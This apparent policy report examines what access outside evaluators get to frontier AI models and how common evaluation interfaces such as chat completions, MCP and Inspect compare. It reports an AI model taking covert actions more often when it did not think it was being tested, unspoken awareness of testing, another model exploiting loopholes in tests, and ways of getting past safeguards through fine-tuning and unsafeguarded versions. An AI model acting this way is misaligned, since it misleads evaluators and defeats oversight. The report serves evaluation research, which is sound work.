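With black-box access, an evaluator sends a prompt and reads the reply, as a customer does, though ideally before the model goes on sale. This tests whether the model will do something when asked, such as write a working computer virus. One success is enough to show that it will, but a failure is inconclusive because another wording might have worked, and nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, black-box tests are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as an odd phrase, that make a model behave differently.

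Even plain answers can help a competitor, who can collect them in bulk and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI suspected that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this through OpenAI's API, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

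### Token probabilities and sampling settings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Sampling settings such as temperature control how it picks. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher temperature it picks others more often.

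Seeing the token probabilities helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, on average. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). An evaluator who can see the probabilities can instead supply the harmful reply and multiply together the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, which gives the one-in-1,000 figure in a single pass. This method needs an API that can score text the evaluator supplies, and it covers only wordings the evaluator has thought of.

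The scores can also reveal details of the model's design. A model calculates them from a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed linear formula. If that list has, say, 4,000 numbers, the scores for 100,000 tokens can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. An outsider who collects enough scores can count the directions to learn the length of the list, which is a clue to the model's size. *Expanding External Access* cites 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered such details from a commercial model.

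### The model's written reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The full text can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back. It can also show that the model suspects it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that raised this possibility during evaluations.

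In a project with OpenAI, Apollo tested whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. The model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, so its ordinary test results were too favourable. The researchers needed more than read access for this experiment, because they had to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text.

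### Versions without safeguards

A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't show whether it is able to. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and many also run classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous prompts and replies. An evaluator can get past both with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and permission to switch off the classifiers. The results show what a user could do after breaking the safeguards. Comparing them with results from the normal version shows how much the safeguards prevent.

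A helpful-only model is dangerous in the wrong hands because it will help with a cyberattack if asked. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. That key worked only for public models, but a key to a helpful-only model would have given the thieves abilities they couldn't buy.

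### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. The evaluator sends the examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator tests the copy. This can show whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it. If the examples contain none of the dangerous knowledge and the ability still returns, the model had it all along. This test matters most for models that customers can fine-tune, since a customer could undo the safety training in the same way.

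A set of examples that removes a model's safeguards would help an attacker, so the evaluator has to store it securely. The evaluator also has to show it to the developer, which could then train the model to resist those examples.

### Activations and weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes from them as it processes a text. Activations may show things that the model never writes down. To look for them, researchers can record activations on two sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and realistic requests, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the sets apart. They then run the probe on new conversations.

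Anthropic used probes of this kind on its Mythos Preview model, along with a tool that translates activations into words. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8 per cent. The higher figure is an estimate, because a probe can also respond to other features that the test prompts share, such as an artificial style. Anthropic also suppressed the activations linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common.

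Apollo argues that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Its reasons are that black-box tests lose value as models get better at recognising them, and that training can more easily change what a model writes than what it computes. At a minimum, Apollo wants outsiders to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with reduced safeguards. It also says that if a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same.

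The experiments on o3 and Mythos Preview support the first part of the argument well. Apollo gives less evidence that activations are hard to disguise, and it has an interest in wider access because it does this kind of testing. The rule of equal access covers new methods without anyone rewriting a list, but it could discourage developers from building better tests, because they would have to share them.

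Giving an evaluator a copy of the weights hands over the whole model. The evaluator can study activations without a copy, because the developer can run the calculations on its own servers and send back the results. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access* found that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Training records and staff

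Some questions about risk concern the company more than any one model. One such question is how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research, because very fast progress could leave little time to make new models safe. METR spent eleven weeks on this question at Anthropic, from August to October 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR staff worked in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. They saw records of training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal studies of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

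METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On the main published measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

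Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to maintain.

Access to private documents also mattered. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the speedup at just below a factor of two, and plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from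 the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public saw only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can examine the argument from the index, but they have to trust METR on the rest, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

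Another METR team, by contrast, worked from a single internal document for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. Where METR had deeper access, it had more evidence for its conclusions but also more information it couldn't publish.

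### Three access levels

In *Expanding External Access*, Jacob Charnock and four colleagues propose levels of access for outside evaluators, covering access to the model, information about it, and time. They were responding to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI law. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. It names three standards of practice, and the paper matches a level to each.

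| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, versions without safeguards | Outline of training topics, system prompt, details of safeguards | At least 20 | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, sampling methods, fine-tuning, classifier responses | Also settings for tools and sampling, internal test methods | At least 20 | "State of the art" |
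| AL3 | Also activations, full access to classifiers, fine-tuning by the evaluator's own formula | Also make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 | "More innovative" |

The match is the paper's own interpretation of the Code, based on what developers had already done. For AL2, the paper cites separate occasions when companies offered fine-tuning, sampling controls or token probabilities, but no company seems to have offered them all together. Basing a standard on existing practice also gives the companies it is meant to guide influence over it, because they decide what that practice is.

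The labels already mean different things in different papers. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1, AL2 and AL3 but put raw reasoning and system prompts at AL2, while Charnock's paper puts both at AL1. A developer that promised an evaluator "AL1" could include the model's reasoning or leave it out, and cite a paper to support either choice. A telephone company that received an order for RJ11 had no such choice, because the FCC's rules listed the contacts.

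### What evaluators have received

The UK AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, often under time pressure. Charnock's paper cites the institute's 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, run jointly with its American counterpart, to argue that longer access would allow clearer conclusions. In 2025 the institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the British and American institutes to attack their safeguards that year, they provided much more: several versions of the classifiers, their scores, details of their design and lists of known weaknesses. Developers seem more willing to give access when they want help with a particular problem.

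Time for evaluation was still short in 2026. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had API access with visible reasoning for 10 working days, half the Code's usual minimum. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and supplemented this with its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

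Access is useful only to people who know how to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about the METR arrangement in October 2026 and added that tests also need to be repeatable.

### Why developers set limits

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and compute, is commercially sensitive. Developers also worry that outsiders might leak or steal the weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which may be scarce before a release.

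In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon leaked onto a public file-sharing network. In May 2026 attackers probed METR's systems and found an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake, but they got no internal data from it.

Hurel and colleagues tried to map such risks in an access–risk matrix, which rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. They developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025. They consulted 39 people in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and took comments on drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

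| Kind of access | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Getting round safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, getting round safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the agreement |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
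| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and surrounding software | Access that outlasts the agreement |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the agreement |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They don't estimate how likely an evaluator is to cause harm, or how much the evaluator adds to existing risk. Ordinary questions get a high rating for the risk of getting round safeguards, but every customer can ask them once a model is on sale, so one more evaluator adds little risk.

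The row for changing internals has a different problem because it groups fine-tuning with direct editing of the weights. If an evaluator fine-tunes a test copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes the copy afterwards, any tampering is deleted with it. The risk is much greater if the evaluator can alter the model that customers use. This difference matters for Apollo's proposal, which includes fine-tuning in the minimum.

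### Safeguards

Most of the proposed protections come from ordinary computer security. Evaluators would get accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what a particular test requires. They would log in with physical security keys, and the developer would record each session. Contracts would require them to report breaches and destroy data afterwards. To protect weights, the developer could use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor where a program can work on data that the people running it cannot see or copy. Evaluators could read sensitive documents in a supervised room on the developer's premises.

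These measures answer some of the developers' objections better than others. Expiring accounts cost little and directly address the concern that access will outlast an agreement. A supervised room can stop someone from copying a file, but not from remembering a training method. Secure enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once. Cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove a result without revealing the data must become more efficient before they can routinely handle large models.

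Session records also show the developer the evaluator's questions. If the developer trains its next model on those questions, the test is no longer valid. An evaluator therefore needs some protection from the developer too.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now. They suggest that, because companies already volunteer for outside tests, the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. That doesn't follow, since a company may willingly offer a week of black-box testing and still find that the drawbacks of sharing activations outweigh the benefits. The better argument for AL2 is that developers have already offered its main additions, token probabilities and fine-tuning, through their APIs.

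### What a protocol could carry

A protocol could provide most of the access that involves running a model. Prompts, sampling settings, probabilities and raw reasoning would fit into labelled fields in a request or a reply. To use a version without safeguards, an evaluator would need only another model name and a key with permission to use it. Fine-tuning takes longer, so the developer's server would have to accept the examples, report progress and return the name of the fine-tuned copy. To repeat Apollo's experiment on o3, evaluators would also need a request that lets a model continue from reasoning they have edited.

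Activations are a harder case. An evaluator could send a probe to the developer's server, which would run it on the model's activations and return only a score. This would keep the weights private and reveal much less than the raw activations. But someone has to train the probe on that particular model first, so the protocol would also need requests for training probes.

Direct inspection of weights or training data requires an enclave or a supervised room, and METR's fifteen interviews required access to people. Developers could share some documents in a standard form, such as a table of dated benchmark scores. Arguments about risk are harder to standardise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether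 a model might try to escape human control.

People also have to check what is behind the interface, because an evaluator who works only through an API has to trust that the model under test is the one the developer will release, and that the "raw" reasoning has not been altered. Volkswagen's cars could report no faults through a standard port while their software cheated on emissions tests. An evaluator with access to the developer's premises could compare the files of the tested model with those of the released one.

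## Which parts of a common evaluation interface already exist?

By the end of 2026, an evaluator could send the same question to most frontier models with only small changes to a program, though no law required this. AI companies built most of the shared parts for paying customers, who wanted to switch between models or connect them to other software. Evaluators use the same parts, which often lack features that only evaluators need.

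### The request format that others copied

OpenAI introduced its chat completions format in 2023. A request is structured text with named fields. The table lists some of the fields that matter for testing, using the names from OpenAI's reference page for the format, *Create chat completion*.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | gpt-6.2-astra | Names the model that should answer |
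| `messages` | "Say hello in one sentence", labelled as the user's | Contains the conversation so far |
| `temperature` | 0.2 | Sets how random the choice of words is |
| `max_completion_tokens` | 500 | Limits the length of the answer and the reasoning together |
| `reasoning_effort` | high | Sets how much the model reasons first |
| `logprobs` | true | Asks for the probability of each token in the answer |
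| `tools` | a search function | Describes functions the model may ask the program to run |

The reply contains the answer, the reason the model stopped, and a token count. The `logprobs` field covers only tokens the model generates, so an evaluator can't use it to measure rare behaviour the quick way, by scoring a harmful reply prepared in advance.

OpenAI maintains the format, and its competitors imitate it. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* tells programmers that they can switch an existing program to Gemini models by changing three lines: the key, the server's address and the model's name. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a similar service meant for people who want to try Claude. Both companies also have their own formats, which offer more features.

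Anthropic and Google can handle the same request quite differently. Anthropic's service ignores `reasoning_effort` and `logprobs` without returning an error. An evaluator who used `reasoning_effort` to compare low and high effort on Claude would unknowingly run the same test twice. Epoch AI found much the same problem with gpt-oss on Amazon's service. Google applies `reasoning_effort` but translates it differently for each model. On Gemini 4 Argon, "minimal" and "low" both become "low".

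Anthropic's service also moves all the system instructions, which set the rules for a conversation, to the start. An evaluator therefore couldn't use it to test whether Claude obeys a new rule that arrives halfway through a long conversation, because Claude would see the rule before the conversation began.

The model's written reasoning causes more trouble, because the original format had no place for it. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a blog post from the software company Mozilla.ai, compared services that claimed compatibility with OpenAI's format. Two put the reasoning in a field called `reasoning_content`, another used `thinking`, and a fourth used `reasoning`. Anthropic's compatibility service doesn't return Claude's reasoning at all.

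OpenAI's own models also differ in what they accept. The field `n` sets how many answers to generate. Newer OpenAI models reject any request that includes it, even with a value of 1, while Anthropic's service accepts it only when the value is 1. A program that always sets `n` to 1 could therefore work with Claude but fail with newer OpenAI models, even though OpenAI designed the format.

### Open Responses changes hands

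OpenAI now recommends its newer format, Responses, for new projects instead of the older one that its competitors have copied. Open Responses, a public specification based on the newer format, can represent reasoning and the steps an agent takes. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a consortium that operates under the Linux Foundation, reports that OpenAI gave it the specification in October 2026.

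Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026) gives control of the specification to a steering committee in which each member has one vote. The project's existing maintainers are its first members, and the project must accept contributors regardless of their competitive interests. OpenAI can still change its own API without asking the committee, which would then have to decide whether to adopt the change.

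In July 2026 the Open Responses website listed Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Hugging Face and nine others as supporters, but not Anthropic or Google. Most supporters host models or make software for running them, so they gain if customers can move easily between models. Anthropic and Google would have to give up some control over their own formats. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out that OpenAI benefits if its competitors must adapt to its design. This benefit is the bonus in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

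The project supplies tests that check whether a company's server follows the specification, much as the FCC's gauges checked the opening of a jack. Willison noted in January 2026 that it had no such tests for the programs that send the requests. An evaluator might therefore blame the model when the harness had parsed a reply incorrectly.

*Multi-Provider Inference API*, an Internet-Draft from October 2025, called the Responses format a de facto standard, which seems premature for frontier models. A year later, Jones wrote in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers* that supporting several providers often still meant maintaining an adapter for each.

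### Connecting a model to tools

Many tests give a model tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect them to the model. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). OpenAI is among the foundation's backers.

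Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can find a fact in a private set of documents. The evaluator writes a small server program that offers one tool, called "search". The harness requests a list of tools from the server and passes their descriptions to the model. When the model calls the tool to search for "otters", the harness sends the server the tool's name and the search term. The server returns the results, and the harness passes them to the model. The same server can work with any model whose harness supports MCP.

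The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software packages. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the figure overstates the number of users, but support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon also suggests wide adoption. In July 2026 the project released a version that removed the opening exchange between client and server. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so a busy service can send it to any of its computers. Older programs needed changes to use the new version, but the project promised to keep features for at least twelve months after announcing their removal.

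MCP doesn't connect an evaluator to the model. One feature, called sampling, let a tool server request text from the model on the other side of the connection, but the July version marked it for removal. MCP also doesn't define tests or how to score them. The project found that people connecting software through MCP spend most of their time on authorization, or deciding who may use what. Evaluators may too, since their access usually has more conditions.

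### How Inspect puts a test together

The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, and anyone may use or change the code. A test in Inspect, called a task, has three main parts. This one asks for the capitals of countries:

```python
@task
def capitals():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("capitals.csv"),
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=match()
    )
```

The dataset is a file of questions and correct answers. The solver processes each question. Here, the solver is `generate()`, which sends the question to the model and waits for a reply, but a harder task could use an agent that runs commands and tries again when they fail. The scorer, `match()`, checks whether the reply ends with the correct answer. For an essay, the evaluator could use a scorer that grades it with a second model.

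As with the question about Australia's capital, the evaluator names the model only when starting the run, and Inspect's adapter for that model's company translates the requests. The adapter also converts each reply into a common format, so the solver and scorer don't need to change with the model.

Evaluators who wrote 100 tests separately for each of ten companies would need 1,000 programs, whereas with Inspect they need 100 tasks and ten adapters. But an adapter can pass on only what the company's API provides, so Inspect can't recover a model's reasoning or token probabilities if the company withholds them.

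The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, as suitable software for evaluators. It notes that both come with many public tests. METR also uses Inspect, although it had designed its own standard.

### METR's Task Standard

METR published its Task Standard in 2024 so that evaluators could exchange tests for agents. These tests are hard to share because they need more than a list of questions. A test of hacking skill, for instance, may need a computer with a particular fault, a hidden file to find, and rules about internet access.

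Under the standard, the author writes a small program whose functions have fixed names. One function lists the tasks, and another gives the instructions for each. Other functions can prepare the computer and score the result, usually from 0 to 1. The harness builds an isolated computer, calls the functions in order and lets the agent work. Any harness that can call the functions can run the test. The standard doesn't specify how the agent connects to its model, and it leaves the agent's design to the evaluator.

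METR ran these tests on its own platform, Vivaria. It later moved its main measurements to Inspect and retested models there, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). METR also wrote software that lets Inspect run tests in the older format, so the existing ones remained usable.

The Task Standard was closer to the FCC's approach, since it was a written specification that anyone could build to. Evaluators seem to have preferred Inspect, a finished program that includes the adapters, tools and log viewer. But a second harness would have no independent specification to follow and would have to copy Inspect's behaviour. If the British institute lost its funding, other users could maintain the code, though they would first have to agree on who should do it.

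### No common format for results

Inspect records each run in a log file with the questions, replies, scores and settings. Other Inspect users can open the file and examine individual answers. Evaluators who use different software would need a converter to read it. Many published evaluations include only a summary of the scores.

The International Network's guide tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It also tells them to record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. It doesn't specify a file format, so two evaluators could follow the guide perfectly and still produce records that no single program could compare.

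The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities, so evaluators design tests and analyse results in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. A shared file format would make those differences easier to see but wouldn't remove them.

### When a company closes its testing service

OpenAI used to offer a testing service called Evals. Customers stored their questions and marking rules on OpenAI's platform and ran them there. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains that customers could also test models from Google, Anthropic and others, and that OpenAI paid up to $200 a month towards the cost. They could add any other model if its server accepted the chat completions format, but tests of outside models couldn't use tools.

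On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the service on 30 November. Existing users could not change their tests after 31 October. OpenAI advised them to move to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Anyone who had built a testing programme around the service had to rebuild it elsewhere, even if they used it mainly to test other companies' models.

An evaluator who ran Inspect on their own computers wouldn't have been affected. But Inspect doesn't help when a company withdraws access to the models themselves. OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning through its API. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. This weakens the case that evaluators who ask for fine-tuning want only what developers already sell, although OpenAI could still provide it by private arrangement.

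OpenAI will also retire o3 from its standard API on 11 December 2026. Apollo Research used that model in its experiment on awareness of testing, and outsiders will then need OpenAI's help to check the finding on the same model. A common interface could, like MCP, require developers to give notice before removing something, but only a separate duty could make them keep an old model running.

### Agreeing on how to test

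Three documents published in 2026 are intended to make evaluations more consistent. They standardise conduct and vocabulary, but none specifies how an evaluator connects to a model.

The International Network's guide, from July 2026, covers automated tests that somebody else has already written. Its most precise advice is for evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance. If they do this on the questions used for the final score, that score will be too high. The guide suggests exploring with two to five questions, using about 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for adjustments, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. It also recommends repeating questions, because a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, and comparing a sample of automatic marks with human ones.

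The guide excludes tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, though it says much of its advice also applies to agents. The excluded tests are among the most important for frontier models. The network's members have therefore agreed on the more settled part of the field, which is a sensible place to start but doesn't cover much of what METR or Apollo does.

In its May 2026 playbook on agents and safeguards, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards resist attack. Evaluators comparing models should give them the same tasks and budget, and use either one harness or a set chosen in advance. Those testing a model's limit should use the strongest realistic setup. Reports should describe that setup and its cost, and explain how the evaluator looked for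 misleading results.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows why the last point matters. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that it had exploited loopholes in some of the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Even if the software had worked perfectly, a reader who saw only the first figure would have greatly overestimated what the model could do.

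OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor". Codex's command-line program is open source, and using Codex gives different evaluators a shared baseline for OpenAI's models. But if every developer asked for the same thing with its own agent, evaluators would have a separate baseline for each company and would still need a shared harness to compare models across companies.

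The third document, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far readers can trust an audit. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its reasoning, some private documents | Any deliberate concealment |
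| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, training records, staff from several departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any system or decision in the company | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the company released. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

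These levels are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month. An AL describes what an evaluator receives, while an AAL describes how much confidence the audit supports. The numbering also differs, since token probabilities belong to AL2 but are part of the access for AAL-1. A contract that promised "level 2" would need to specify the scale.

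### What has converged, and what hasn't

The chat completions format has become a de facto standard for sending a model a question and getting an answer. OpenAI's largest competitors accept it because it makes their models easier for OpenAI's customers to try, although no regulator required them to. Only the basic fields work reliably across companies. For reasoning and token probabilities, an evaluator still has to read each company's documentation and check that settings have taken effect.

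MCP has reached a similar position for tools. Its implementations vary less because companies adopted the protocol itself instead of imitating it. Competitors will evidently use each other's interfaces when customers want them to, since OpenAI backs MCP, which Anthropic designed, and Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

Inspect is the closest to a de facto standard for running tests, at least among government institutes and specialist evaluators. It has far fewer users than the other two, and the companies whose models are tested don't have to do anything to support it. Open Responses may replace the older request format, but Anthropic and Google would have to support it first.

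Evaluators still have to negotiate for most of what they need beyond an ordinary customer's access, including access before release, versions of the model without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, internal documents and the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant access to private information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies often differ in what they want from outside evaluators and how they work with them.

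An evaluator with an Inspect test can therefore run it on two companies' public models in an afternoon. To run it on their unreleased models with the safeguards off, the evaluator has to negotiate with each company separately, and may then have to write extra code for each because the companies provide the additional information in different forms.

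## Do AI systems differ too much for one interface?

The telephones that Americans plugged in under the 1976 rules all did much the same job on the same kind of line. The Bell System had designed both sides of the boundary, so its engineers already knew the voltages and signals. AI developers have never had a common connection like the telephone line.

Some models accept only text, while others also accept images, audio or a view of a computer screen. Some developers run a search tool on their own servers and offer it with the model, and others leave customers to supply their own tools. During a long task, one product may summarise its earlier work to save space, while another may drop the oldest messages. Developers offer reasoning levels such as "high", "xhigh" and "max", but each defines its own levels. They also use different safeguards and replace their models every few months.

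These differences affect results as well as formats, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). When a model works on a long task, the harness controls how much of the earlier work the model sees at each step, runs its commands, checks the output and determines when to retry or stop. The model retains nothing between steps except what the harness feeds back. Its score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

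A common interface that handles every model identically will suit some models better than others, so the scores will partly measure how well each model fits the interface. But if the interface adjusts to each model, the models no longer take the same test.

### One line for telephones and modems

The best reply seems to be that RJ11 did not make devices alike. Telephones, modems and answering machines did quite different jobs through the same two contacts, and burglar alarms got a separate jack on the same line.

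When the rules began, households could get little besides basic telephones from their telephone companies, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000). Advanced telephones, computer modems and equipment for people with disabilities came later, and many of these devices plugged into existing telephone sockets.

A specification for AI could cover just as little. It would define how a program names a model, labels content as text, image or sound, passes on a tool's output and receives error messages. A text-only model's server would return a standard error if sent a picture. Developers could add their own fields for unusual features, as car makers do with their own fault codes, and could replace the model behind the connection whenever they liked.

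A common interface can accommodate differences in inputs and tools, and existing formats already do much of this. Differences in memory and reasoning are harder to accommodate, because two developers can accept the same field and handle it differently. For example, the same reasoning setting could make one model use more tokens than another. The specification could at least require each reply to report what the server did, such as how many tokens the model spent on reasoning.

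### What a meter at the plug could measure

A laboratory could test a telephone by attaching a meter where the cord met the wall. If the signal power stayed under the limit, the telephone passed, and another laboratory with an accurate meter would get the same result. This worked because the FCC was concerned with harm to the network rather than the quality of the telephone, and any such harm had to pass through the plug.

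Evaluators of AI usually care how good a model is at something, such as hacking, but the connection shows only what the model did on one occasion. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to break into. OpenAI reports that when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the upper limit. Even the larger budget therefore gave only a lower bound on ability, whereas testing a telephone for longer does not raise its measured power.

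The harness can matter as much as the budget. Zhang and colleagues collected scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The model solved 45.9 per cent in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL. On a smaller set of software tasks, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46 per cent in a harness built for such work and 12 per cent in a general-purpose one. These scores come from public leaderboards, where other things may have changed along with the harness.

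*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests prompting more directly. It ran three older models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, using four prompting methods and keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with one method and six with another. All three models did worst when asked to write a thought before each action. But each model tried each task only once per method, and chance alone could move a score by about two tasks, so this experiment can't establish much by itself.

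A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro from Scale AI and Reflection AI. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The others, Pi and OpenCode, have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

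| Model | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in Pi | Solved in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between the tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, differences between the models 2.7 per cent and differences between the harnesses 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

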